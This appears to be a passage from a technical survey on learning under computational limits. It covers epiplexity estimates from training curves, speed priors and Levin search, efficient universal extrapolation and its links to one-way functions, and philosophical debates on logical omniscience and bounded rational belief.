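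The proof uses a good model as a test for telling the generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose a fast model P gives some strings a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)), so it saves at least t bits on each compared with the coin hypothesis. Probabilities add up to at most one, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most 2^(−t). Checking whether P saves t bits on a string is an efficient test, so the generator can produce one of these strings with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε. Summing these bounds over t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most 1 + nε bits. A longer program can therefore save almost nothing, so the best program is hardly longer than the one for coin tosses.

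Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit, by contrast stays at a few thousand bits, because a program with the right seed built in runs quickly. Epiplexity avoids this low value because it requires one program for all possible outputs, and a program with one seed built in fails on nearly all of them.

This solution depends on treating the seed as random. If X is the output of one fixed seed, the time-bounded entropy falls to almost zero. The definition limits the time to run P* but not the time to find it, so part of Finzi and colleagues' objection to V-information also applies to the formal definition of epiplexity. Their practical estimates, described below, do include training time. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly describes epiplexity as a static quantity, measuring how much structure is available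 in principle, independently of how learning happens.

The theorem above gives an upper limit on epiplexity for one kind of data. Finzi and colleagues prove a lower limit for some n-bit random variables. Assuming that one-way functions exist, these have an epiplexity of at least the order of log n. For n equal to a million, log₂ n is about 20, so the guaranteed structure is tiny compared with what large trained networks appear to store. The proof combines a random string with the output of a keyed function that no efficient test can distinguish from a random function. A program with the key built in compresses the data, and a counting argument shows that for some keys no very short program does as well. The key counts as structure under the formal definition, but an efficient learner could not normally find it from the data.

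### Estimating epiplexity from training curves

Nobody can search all programs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe the trained network. The network's raw size would greatly overstate that number because its parameters are highly compressible. The simpler of their two methods uses the training curve, which plots the loss on each piece of data just before the network trains on it.

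Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token (a unit of data, such as a character or a pixel) using the network's prediction, and both networks then train on that token. They repeat this for the rest of the data. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses along the training curve, and it is enough to reconstruct both the data and the trained network. Subtracting the cost of encoding the same data with the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

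estimated epiplexity = Σ (loss when the token arrives − loss of the final network on that token)

The amount of information a bounded observer can learn from data is the area between its training loss curve and the curve's final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 6 to 4 bits per token over ten million tokens and then stays there, the area is ten million bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases.

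The first method's subtraction is only a heuristic, because both terms are upper bounds and the difference between two upper bounds need not be a bound. The second method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts only the divergence between their predictions at each step. This gives an explicit code for the student with a known running time, but takes 2 to 10 times as long as the first. Estimates from the first method are typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

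Both methods assume that a well-tuned network is a good substitute for the best program. A network that reached the same predictions more slowly would have a larger area under its loss curve without having learned any more. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by searching for the network size and amount of training that minimise the total description length within a limit on computation, but they search only one family of networks and a limited number of settings. They expect the remaining errors not to change the ranking of datasets that differ greatly, which is plausible but not proven.

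### What the experiments found

The first experiments used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1, and a fixed rule determines a cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The estimates covered 100 million tokens of output.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
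|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and easy to reverse | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | High | Low |
| 54 | Patterns that move and interact | Medium | High |

All three rules are deterministic and equally short, so an observer with unlimited computing power could predict the output exactly with a tiny program. The differences come entirely from limits on the observer's computing power.

A further experiment showed that a predictor may have to learn more than is needed to generate the data. Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 for four steps to a row of 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. With h cells hidden, the loss fell to the theoretical minimum of h bits, but the computation required grew exponentially with h. This pattern fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possible values of the hidden cells and eliminating those that the output contradicts. The source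 doesn't need this search because it already has the hidden cells. The estimated epiplexity also increased with h.

The order of the data also affects how much a bounded observer can learn. An unbounded observer would have the same total loss whether it predicted X and then Y or Y and then X. But networks trained on eight steps of rule 30 reached the theoretical minimum loss when predicting forwards and not when predicting backwards. In the same study, networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters were trained on records of chess games, with a test set of 5 billion tokens. One version of the data gave the moves first, followed by the final position, which can be calculated easily from them. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer the moves that led to it. With larger amounts of compute, the position-first version had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity.

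The comparison of text with images used the same procedure on web text, chess records and small greyscale images. Each test set again had 5 billion tokens, and computation was limited to 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Over 99 percent of the information in the images was random, mostly in the exact brightness of each pixel.

They also estimated larger datasets from published scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls as networks and training sets grow. With unlimited computation, their formula for a dataset of D tokens is

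S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly more data reduces the loss. For a trillion tokens, their constants give about 90 billion bits for language and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Replacing the pixels with codes for larger visual patterns raises the image figure to about 14 billion. Even for language, epiplexity is only about 3 percent of the total description.

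These figures support the claim that the amount of data is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from it. They are weaker evidence that text generally has more structure than images, because changing only how the images are encoded nearly triples their epiplexity.

### Whether more structure helps with other tasks

Finzi and colleagues propose that structure learned from one kind of data can help with another. They trained networks from both chess experiments on 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. The networks that had seen the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. In another comparison, a method that favours data whose loss is falling fastest produced higher estimated epiplexity and better results on later tests. Choosing such data tends to enlarge the area under the curve, so the higher estimate is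 unsurprising. The better test results are more informative, but they do not show that epiplexity caused the improvement.

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) tested whether a general measure of structure must predict success on a particular task. Each artificial sequence had a long background pattern and a short ending that could contain a clue to a label. Dataset A had stronger background patterns than dataset B, but only about 10 percent of its sequences had an informative clue, compared with about 95 percent in B. A scored higher on Li's measure in all three runs. But when the background symbols changed, networks trained on B identified the labels more accurately in two of the three.

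Li's measure was essentially the lowest loss on held-out data, which corresponds more closely to time-bounded entropy than to epiplexity, so this is not a direct test of epiplexity. But the general objection is sound, because a dataset can contain a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues accept this, and say that epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any specific task.

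Other work aims to make the measure more practical. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimation method naturally gives a signal on each batch of data that takes little compute and could directly guide training. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) replaces the final loss in the estimate with the current loss, so that a program can choose or generate data during training.

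### Why a bounded observer needs gliders

The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules produce stable blocks, patterns that oscillate, and gliders, groups of five live cells that move diagonally by one cell every four steps.

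Suppose a board of 2,000 by 2,000 cells contains a single glider, and an observer wants to predict the board after 4,000 steps. Applying the rules to every cell takes 16 billion updates. An observer who recognises the glider can move it 1,000 cells along the diagonal, as long as it doesn't reach the edge.

An observer with unlimited computing power doesn't need the concept of a glider to predict Conway's Game of Life. A short program that applies the rules already predicts every board perfectly, so adding a description of gliders would make the program longer without reducing its loss. An observer without time to run every step can make better predictions with a catalogue of patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions. A 200-bit catalogue entry is worth including if it reduces the expected log loss by more than 200 bits. The bounded observer's best program can therefore be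 much longer than the program that generates the data.

Finzi and colleagues use this idea to define a kind of emergence. A process shows it if two observers with different time limits find about the same amount of structure in one step, but over many steps the observer with less time finds more, by an amount that grows without limit as the system gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

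The evidence comes from 64 steps of rule 54, which also produces gliders. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the networks improved. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from learning many emergent patterns to learning the simple rule, but they infer this from the description lengths and did not identify the patterns inside the networks.

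They expect such falls to be rare with natural data. A short program that simulated the laws of physics might in principle describe text or photographs with far less structure than a trained network contains. Yudkowsky imagined a search through simple universes of this kind for the falling apple. But no physical observer could run the program for long enough, so the data would still have high epiplexity for all of them.

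## Versions of Solomonoff induction with limited time or memory

An observer who can't run every step of the Game of Life may predict it better with a longer program that finishes in time. Solomonoff's prior doesn't account for this, because it weights programs only by their length. Several constructions account for limited time or memory by changing the prior or how a predictor conditions on the history.

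### Levin search

In the early 1970s, Levin described a way to run all programs in parallel so that those that are both short and fast finish first. The search proceeds in phases, and in phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 3, for example, each one-bit program runs for four steps, each two-bit program for two and each three-bit program for one. Each extra bit halves the number of steps a program is given but doubles the number of programs, so the programs of each length get 2^i steps in total.

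A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i exactly when

|p| + log₂ t ≤ i

The left-hand side increases by one when the program gets one bit longer or its running time doubles. For a 20-bit program that needs about 1,000 steps, it is about 30. Filan, Hutter and Leike calculate in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) that the first k phases take 2^(k+1)(k − 1) + 2 steps in total. The first 30 phases therefore take about 6 × 10^10 steps, or roughly a minute at a billion steps a second.

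If we can check whether a solution is correct, Levin search finds one in about 2^|p| times as many steps as the best program p, where |p| is the program's length in bits. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it is enormous for all but the shortest programs. For the unsolved file from *Challenge*, the program's length matters far more than its running time. Ten minutes at a billion steps a second is about 2^39 steps. If the program is 300 bits long, its length multiplies that number by about 2^300, so the search would take more than 2^339 steps to reach it.

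### From a search to a prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, used this search in 2002 to define a computable alternative to the universal prior, which he called the Speed Prior. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it equals

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Length counts twice in this formula. They propose a variant in which it counts once:

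S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

Suppose two programs print the same history. One has 20 bits and takes 2^30 steps, and the other has 30 bits and takes 2^12.

| Program | Universal prior | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 2^30 steps | 2^(−20) | 2^(−70) | 2^(−50) |
| 30 bits, 2^12 steps | 2^(−30) | 2^(−72) | 2^(−42) |

The universal prior favours the shorter program by 1,024 to 1, and Schmidhuber's prior favours it by 4 to 1. The variant instead favours the faster program, by 256 to 1.

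Under both speed priors, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most about 1/t. For the variant, this is because every program p for such a string takes more than t steps, so p's weight is less than 2^(−|p|)/t, and the terms 2^(−|p|) add up to at most one. As the history grows, programs that are much slower than the fastest accurate ones also lose all influence on the prediction.

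### How well the speed priors predict

The loss bounds again come from dominance. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of the sequence in n³ steps. The variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n³, so the predictor's total log loss is at most

100 + 3 log₂ n

which is about 160 bits for a million observations. The ideal predictor's loss would be at most 100 bits however long the sequence. The speed penalty therefore replaces a constant bound with one that grows logarithmically. Since every wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, the predictor makes at most 160 wrong guesses in the first million.

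Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for random sources if an algorithm can compute the source's probabilities, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. Let L_n be the expected number of mistakes in n predictions by a forecaster who knows the source. The expected excess for a predictor that uses the variant is at most

2D_n + 2√(L_n D_n)

where D_n grows no faster than a multiple of log n. The proof turns the source into a program that reads coin tosses. The program assigns each possible history an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the history's probability. It treats the coin tosses as the binary digits of a number and prints a bit whenever they determine which interval the number is in. A history x then needs only about −log₂ μ(x) tosses, and printing it takes polynomial time.

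This proof gives no useful bound for Schmidhuber's prior, because counting the tosses twice squares the probability of the history. For a fair coin, the bound allows an extra loss of one bit per toss. Filan and colleagues suspect that Schmidhuber's prior actually predicts some random sources poorly, but they have not proved it. Their results on computing time favour his prior.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | The variant |
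|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on a sequence that a fast program prints | Logarithmic | Logarithmic |
| Bound on the extra mistakes for a fast random source | None known | About √(n log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior for any history | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence that a fast program prints | Polynomial | Exponential |

Under the first time bound, a history of 100 bits could take about 2^200 steps. For the variant, the known algorithm would need about 2^100 phases of Levin search, each taking about twice as long as the one before. The variant takes longer because programs longer than k bits may still contribute about 1/k of the total probability, so the algorithm has to run many phases before it can ignore the remaining programs.

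No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely on every history. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a sequence that a fast program prints but the algorithm always predicts incorrectly, which contradicts the logarithmic bound on mistakes.

A predictor can run in polynomial time if we fix the limits in advance. Vladimir Vovk showed how to build one in 1989. It learns every source whose probabilities can be computed by an algorithm that runs within a chosen polynomial time and uses a number of program bits that grows only logarithmically. It offers no guarantee for sources that need a larger polynomial. The variant of the Speed Prior covers every polynomial, but it can't itself be computed in polynomial time.

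Penalising slow programs doesn't account for the time needed to find fast ones. In the seed example, suppose a program that contains the generator and the correct seed is 2,128 bits long and prints a million bits in 2^30 steps. The variant then predicts the generator's output with a total loss of at most 2,158 bits, while an efficient agent would lose about a million bits if the generator is secure. The speed priors are therefore better models of a world in which data come from fast processes than of a reasoner with little time. Logical induction (see the next section) instead gives probabilities to the results of calculations that an agent has not finished.

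### Sampling from a time-bounded universal distribution

A predictor can also limit time by running a universal machine for only t steps on t coin tosses. The time-bounded universal distribution Q_t(x) is the probability that the output is x. Sampling from Q_t is easy because it only requires tossing the coins and running the machine. It is much harder to condition on a history, which means sampling only from the outputs that begin with what the agent has observed. If the agent keeps rerunning the machine on new coin tosses until an output matches, a history of 50 irregular bits will take about 2^50 attempts.

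A better procedure goes back to a 1990 paper by Russell Impagliazzo and Levin. Its running time grows exponentially with a quantity called the history's computational depth:

depth of x = −log₂ Q_t(x) − K(x)

Here K(x) is the history's Kolmogorov complexity. The depth is small for a million zeros, because a short, fast program prints them, so both terms are small. It is also small for a million coin tosses, because both terms are close to a million. A string is deep if a short program prints it but needs far more than t steps. With a time limit of one minute, the file from *Challenge* would be deep unless a much faster program of moderate length also prints it.

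A history from a source with an s-bit program can have a depth of order s. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the procedure might therefore need about 2^1,000 steps. Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* by dividing the history into blocks. Goldberg and colleagues explain the method in their survey.

### Earlier blocks as advice

The predictor treats the earlier blocks as advice, so every candidate program can read them but doesn't have to print them. It conditions only on the context, which is the part of the current block that has already arrived. A candidate program has to print the context before it can predict the next symbol.

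For example, suppose the source chooses 1,000 random bits at the start and repeats them forever. A program that has to print the entire history must contain those 1,000 bits, but one that can read the earlier blocks needs only a short instruction to copy them.

This division reduces the running time because the total depth of a typical history is at most of order s, however long the history is. Ignoring constant factors, if there are b blocks, the average depth of a block given the earlier ones is at most s/b + log₂ t. With enough blocks, this is about log₂ t, and the sampling procedure takes roughly 2^(log₂ t), or t, steps. (The constant factors turn this into some fixed power of t.)

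The blocks also have to be long. By dominance, Q_t assigns a history at least about 2^(−s) times the probability that the source assigns it. The average error per block, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is therefore at most of the order of s/b + log₂ t bits. In a block of w symbols, the log₂ t term adds only about (log₂ t)/w bits of error per symbol, whereas with one-symbol blocks an error of log₂ t bits per symbol would make the prediction useless. This is why the predictor can't put the whole history into the advice.

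Suppose a source of 1,000 bits has a time limit of 2^30 steps, and the predicted and true distributions for the next symbol must be within a statistical distance of 0.1 of each other in at least 90 percent of cases. Ignoring constants, each block needs about 30,000 symbols, and about 33 blocks are enough.

### The efficient extrapolation theorem

The argument about blocks assumes that the depth of a whole history is at least roughly the sum of its blocks' depths. This assumption can fail when computing time is limited. Describing two large primes and their product takes hardly more bits than describing the primes alone, since a fast program can multiply. But if we describe the product first, a fast program still needs a substantial hint to find the primes, unless factoring is easy. Describing the product and then the primes therefore takes more bits than describing them together.

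Hirahara and Nanashima exclude such cases by assuming that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. For every string x of n bits and every time limit t, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 2/3, a number between

K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n)

This is the gap version of the problem. It allows any answer between the two complexities, so the algorithm doesn't have to calculate either one exactly.

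The theorem states that if a randomised algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time, an efficient predictor exists for every source with a program of at most s bits and a running time of at most t. Let ε be the largest acceptable statistical distance between the predicted and true distributions for the next symbol. Let δ be the acceptable probability of exceeding it at a randomly chosen position. If each symbol has n bits, then, apart from logarithmic factors, the predictor needs at most about

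n² s / (ε⁶ δ⁵)

symbols. Its running time is polynomial in n, s, t, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the sequence. The table uses one-bit symbols, s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Predictor | Bound on observations | Value here | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | s/(ε²δ) | 10^6 | Unlimited |
| Survey's simplified method | s/(ε²δ) | 10^6 | Polynomial in t only if δ is fixed |
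| Full theorem | n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 10^14 | Polynomial in all the parameters |

At 1,000 observations a second, a million observations take about 17 minutes and 10^14 take more than 3,000 years. Both observation counts are upper bounds, so they don't show that efficient prediction needs a hundred million times more data. The survey lists proving the full theorem with the smaller bound as an open problem.

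The extra observations keep the running time polynomial as δ shrinks. The simplified method does without them, and its running time grows roughly like t to the power of a constant divided by δ. If that constant were 1, predicting a source that runs for a million steps would take about 10^60 steps when δ is 0.1. Neither version is practical, and both depend on an assumption that would make modern cryptography impossible.

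### Efficient extrapolation and one-way functions

To see why, suppose an algorithm could solve the gap problem and were given the million bits from the seed example. If the bits come from coin tosses, K(x) is almost certainly close to a million, so the estimate must be too. If they come from the generator, a fast program of a few thousand bits prints them, so the estimate can't be much higher than that. The algorithm could therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. The same method would work against every pseudorandom generator, so no one-way functions would exist.

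An efficient predictor for all fast sources would have the same consequence even without the gap assumption, because it would soon learn to predict the generator's output. Goldberg and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, even much weaker kinds of learning are impossible, including predicting the labels of a randomly chosen circuit slightly better than chance.

Impagliazzo and Levin's work gives a result in the other direction, which *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states for a known program that uses random bits. The task is to find, from the program's output alone, random bits that could have produced it, chosen with nearly the right probabilities. If the output is the start of a sequence, the predictor can run the program on those bits to see what comes next. An efficient method that works at infinitely many input lengths exists for every such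 program if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

This also covers unknown sources if the known program is a universal machine running on random input. But a method that succeeds on average may still fail on a complicated source. A source with a 20-bit program accounts for about one in a million of the machine's outputs. If the method fails on one output in a billion overall, it can fail on at most about one in a thousand from that source. A source with a 1,000-bit program accounts for only 2^(−1,000) of the outputs, so the method could fail on every output from that source and still have an excellent average. The efficient extrapolation theorem covers such sources, but it assumes that the estimate of complexity is good for every string.

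The main theorem of *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) implies that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is hard to calculate for a noticeable share of random strings. One half of the proof uses a function that takes a program and its length, runs the program for a fixed time, and returns the length together with the output. Anyone who could invert this function could find the complexity of a string by pairing the string with each possible length and taking the smallest length for which the inversion succeeds. So if the complexity is hard to calculate, the function must be hard to invert.

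Efficient estimates for every string would therefore make efficient extrapolation possible, which would mean that one-way functions do not exist. Goldberg and colleagues leave open how their strong form of extrapolation relates to the standard conjectures. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) studied a hypothetical world where many problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions do not exist, in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. Researchers had regarded this as the worst possible world, with neither fast algorithms nor secure encryption. Hirahara and Nanashima call it "a wonderland for machine learning" because universal extrapolation would solve many learning tasks efficiently.

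Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so the assumption of the efficient extrapolation theorem is probably false. The theorem's proof fails without an efficient way to estimate complexity. The existence of one-way functions, which encryption relies on, would rule out an efficient universal predictor, but a predictor for a narrower class of sources may still be efficient.

*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves a similar barrier for quantum computers, even though they could factor large numbers. If one-way puzzles exist, no efficient quantum algorithm can solve the general task of predicting quantum data from a polynomial number of observations. One-way puzzles are a quantum counterpart of one-way functions, and assuming they exist is weaker than assuming one-way functions do.

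### Induction without perfect memory

All the predictors above can read the full history, but a person has to work from memory. What a memory indicates about the past depends on what the person believes about the world. The essay *Solomonoff induction without perfect memory* therefore starts from the agent's present state and infers both the past and the future from it.

The essay represents the agent's state, including all its memories, as a single whole number. A hypothesis is a program that generates an infinite sequence of such states. The agent looks for programs whose sequences contain its present state, and prefers programs that are short and reach the state early. If a program reaches the state at position 1,000, the earlier states in its sequence describe a possible past and the later states a possible future.

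The penalty for reaching the state late is necessary because a very short program that counts 0, 1, 2, … eventually reaches every possible state. If the agent has recorded 1,000 bits, one at a time, its state is a number of about 1,000 binary digits. A realistic program might reach it at position 1,000, while the counting program would need about 2^1,000 steps. But too large a penalty would favour a program that contains the present state and repeats it forever, because that program reaches the state immediately, though it needs many extra bits to specify it. The essay uses a penalty that suppresses both hypotheses by about the same amount.

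The essay suggests, without proof, that an agent could use this method to infer the rules of some cellular automata from a single late state. It gives no bound on the number of mistakes. One reader objected that an agent could store its past observations as the shortest program that prints them. The length of the memory would then depend on which hypothesis is true, which the choice of penalty does not allow for. The method is uncomputable, like the original, so it doesn't save any computation.

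If an agent uses this method repeatedly without recording its past states, its predictions depend only on its present state. The apparent laws of its world may then change at random from one step to the next, and the agent can't notice because it would have to remember something about the earlier laws to detect the change.

An agent with a fixed list of hypotheses can often use much less memory by storing only a weight for each hypothesis and whatever that hypothesis needs for its next prediction. It can then discard the observations after each update. If the hypotheses are a finite list of possible biases for a coin, the weights alone are enough. Discarding the observations doesn't change the agent's predictions as long as the list stays the same. But if the agent later thinks of a new hypothesis, it can't test that hypothesis on the discarded observations.

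### Neural networks as approximations

A neural network can learn to predict sequences without searching through programs each time. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Universal Predictors* by running random programs on a universal machine and training several kinds of network to predict the output one symbol at a time. After training, the networks' parameters were fixed, and the networks had to approximate the ideal predictor's conditioning on earlier symbols. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

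The programs in such an experiment have to stop after a limited time, so the training data are essentially samples from a time-bounded universal distribution. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss on these data conditions this distribution on the history. Training therefore pushes the network towards approximating this calculation, which is difficult to carry out directly.

The data cover only a small part of the distribution. In a trillion random programs, any particular program of much more than 40 bits is unlikely to appear even once, because 2^40 is about a trillion. To predict the output of longer programs, the network has to generalise from shorter or similar ones. It can also have a low average loss and still fail completely on some sources. For example, a secure generator with a starting weight of 2^(−2,000) would almost never appear in training, and no efficient network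 could learn to predict its output anyway.

Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether ordinary networks are biased towards simplicity when learning rules that assign 0 or 1 to each string of bits. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, they measured simplicity by how well a standard method could compress each rule. Complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones, but networks with random parameters produce any given simple rule far more often than any given complex one, which roughly cancels the difference in numbers. The bias weakened when the researchers changed the spread of the random parameters.

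Wilson (2025) argues more generally in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a learner can allow a very wide range of hypotheses as long as it mildly prefers the simpler ones that fit the data. The universal prior combines breadth and a preference for simplicity in the same way. This comparison may explain why a large network doesn't have to overfit, but it doesn't imply that the network is universal.

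Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff induction to help explain modern deep learning, and quotes Grau-Moya and colleagues' statement that the method "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". He doubts that it can serve as a foundation for machine learning, because every computable method, including a network that predicts badly, counts as an approximation to some universal predictor.

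His objection does not undermine the experiments. Mingard and colleagues measured a preference in particular networks and showed that changing that preference affects how well they learn, which is evidence about those networks whether or not Solomonoff's theory is correct. Grau-Moya and colleagues fixed a universal machine before training, so their networks had a definite target. Real text and images do not come with a universal machine, so to explain why a network predicts them well, researchers need to identify the patterns that its design and training favour and show that the data contain those patterns. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the success of machine learning does not conflict with the cryptographic limits, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn every rule that a small circuit computes.

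## What a bounded agent ought to believe

An agent with limited time or memory will miss some of what its data support. Whether this is a mistake is a question about rationality, which the theory of computation does not answer. It is a mistake according to the standard theory of rational belief, under which every agent should reason like the ideal predictor.

### Logical omniscience

Bayesians usually hold that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. These laws give every logical truth a probability of 1, and if A implies B, they make B at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows how demanding this is with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner is logically omniscient,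 meaning it already knows every consequence of what it accepts.

The ideal predictor always knows what a given program prints, even when it doesn't know which program is the source. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, which only observation can remove, from logical uncertainty, which thinking can reduce. A person may not know how a coin landed because they haven't looked, or may not know a digit of π because they haven't calculated it.

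In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) asks whether it was irrational to doubt Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Wiles's first proof contained an error, so some doubt was reasonable even after he presented it.

### Mercury's orbit and the problem of old evidence

The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains most of this motion. By the 1880s, however, astronomers had measured a further 43 arcseconds or so per century that Newton's theory did not explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In November 1915 Einstein derived the missing amount from general relativity. In each orbit, his theory moves the perihelion by an extra

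6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) radians

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is about 0.104 arcseconds, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43. The calculation could have come out differently. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had obtained only 18 arcseconds from an earlier version of the theory.

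The derivation raised confidence in general relativity, although the observation was decades old. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule seems unable to explain this. If a physicist is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1, and for any hypothesis H

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

The old evidence therefore cannot raise the probability of H.

Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that physicists did learn something in 1915, the logical fact that general relativity yields 43 arcseconds. Suppose a physicist who hasn't done the calculation gives the theory a probability of 0.1. The theory's equations must give the observed figure if it is true but might give many others if it is false, so the physicist puts the chance of agreement in that case at 1/50. Learning that the equations give the observed figure multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 50, from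 1:9 to 50:9, and raises its probability to about 0.85. A logically omniscient physicist could not learn anything this way, because they would have given the result of the calculation probability 1 from the start.

Garber's answer explains why confidence rose in 1915, but it does not fully explain why Mercury's orbit is evidence. The orbit also supports general relativity for a student who learns the theory and the derivation on the same day, even though that student has always known what the theory predicts. We can measure this lasting support by comparing how probable the rival theories make the orbit, as Rathmanner and Hutter do for the ideal predictor. Newton's theory could have accommodated the orbit by adding an unseen planet, but only if somebody chose the planet's mass and position to fit, whereas general relativity needed no such adjustment. By this comparison, the anomaly favoured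 general relativity before anyone had thought of the theory.

### Ideal and capacity-relative support

There are two opposing views of a physicist who knew of the anomaly and the theory but had not done the calculation. One is that evidence supports whatever an ideal reasoner would conclude from it, so the physicist falls short but has a good excuse. The other is that what people ought to believe depends on what they can work out, so the physicist has made no mistake.

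Dogramaci discusses the philosopher David Christensen's argument for the ideal standard. In the example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she is not confident that she is in danger. This is clearly irrational. Christensen argues that eliminating every failure of this kind would, in the limit, produce logical omniscience. Proofs support his argument, since a long proof can consist entirely of steps as simple as the one Kelly missed.

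Dogramaci replies that Kelly's failure is irrational because she ought to care whether she is in danger and can easily see that she is. Most consequences of our beliefs are either unimportant to us or hard to see. The belief that birds fly implies that birds fly or the moon is cheese, but drawing that conclusion would only clutter the mind, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman observed. Lack of interest can excuse us from drawing trivial conclusions like this one, but it doesn't explain why we may doubt hard ones. Many mathematicians cared deeply about Fermat's theorem and were still entitled to doubt it because they had no proof.

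In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested that a person must give a logical truth a probability of 1 only if they know that it is a logical truth. The probability they give to "A or B" must equal the sum of the probabilities of A and B only if they know that A and B cannot both be true. Dogramaci applies these rules only to claims that the person considers or ought to consider, and bases them on what the person is in a position to know, so nobody can escape the rules by refusing to think.

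Hacking's rules concern only the resulting probabilities, but Dogramaci also adds rules about how to reason. Suppose a detective knows that either the butler or the maid, but not both, committed a murder. If the detective gives the butler a probability of 0.7 and the maid 0.5, Dogramaci's rules require the detective to revise these probabilities on the basis of that knowledge until they add up to 1.

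*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2021) defends the ideal standard without rejecting the everyday one. On Carr's account, "ought" refers to the best of the possibilities that we treat as open. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true and rely on the same library rules, but the second holds more circumstances fixed. In the same way, people ought never to forget evidence, but people who have forgotten some ought to hold beliefs that fit what they remember. Unlike ideal standards, everyday standards allow for some cognitive limits.

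### A test case

The two positions differ sharply in the seed example. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the agent receives the generator's output or further coin tosses, and the agent receives the generator's output. An ideal reasoner would be almost certain that the generator was the source.

If the generator is secure, any efficient procedure for estimating the probability that it is the source gives almost the same distribution of answers whether or not it is the source. An agent that always answers 0.5 has a log loss of one bit. An agent that always answers 0.999 loses almost nothing when the generator is the source and about 10 bits when it isn't, or about 5 bits on average. The bounded agent therefore does best by answering 0.5.

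This answer is an excusable failure by the ideal standard but exactly right by the capacity-relative one. The capacity-relative standard seems better for judging what the agent should believe, because copying the ideal reasoner's confidence without being able to distinguish the sources as that reasoner can would only make the agent less accurate.

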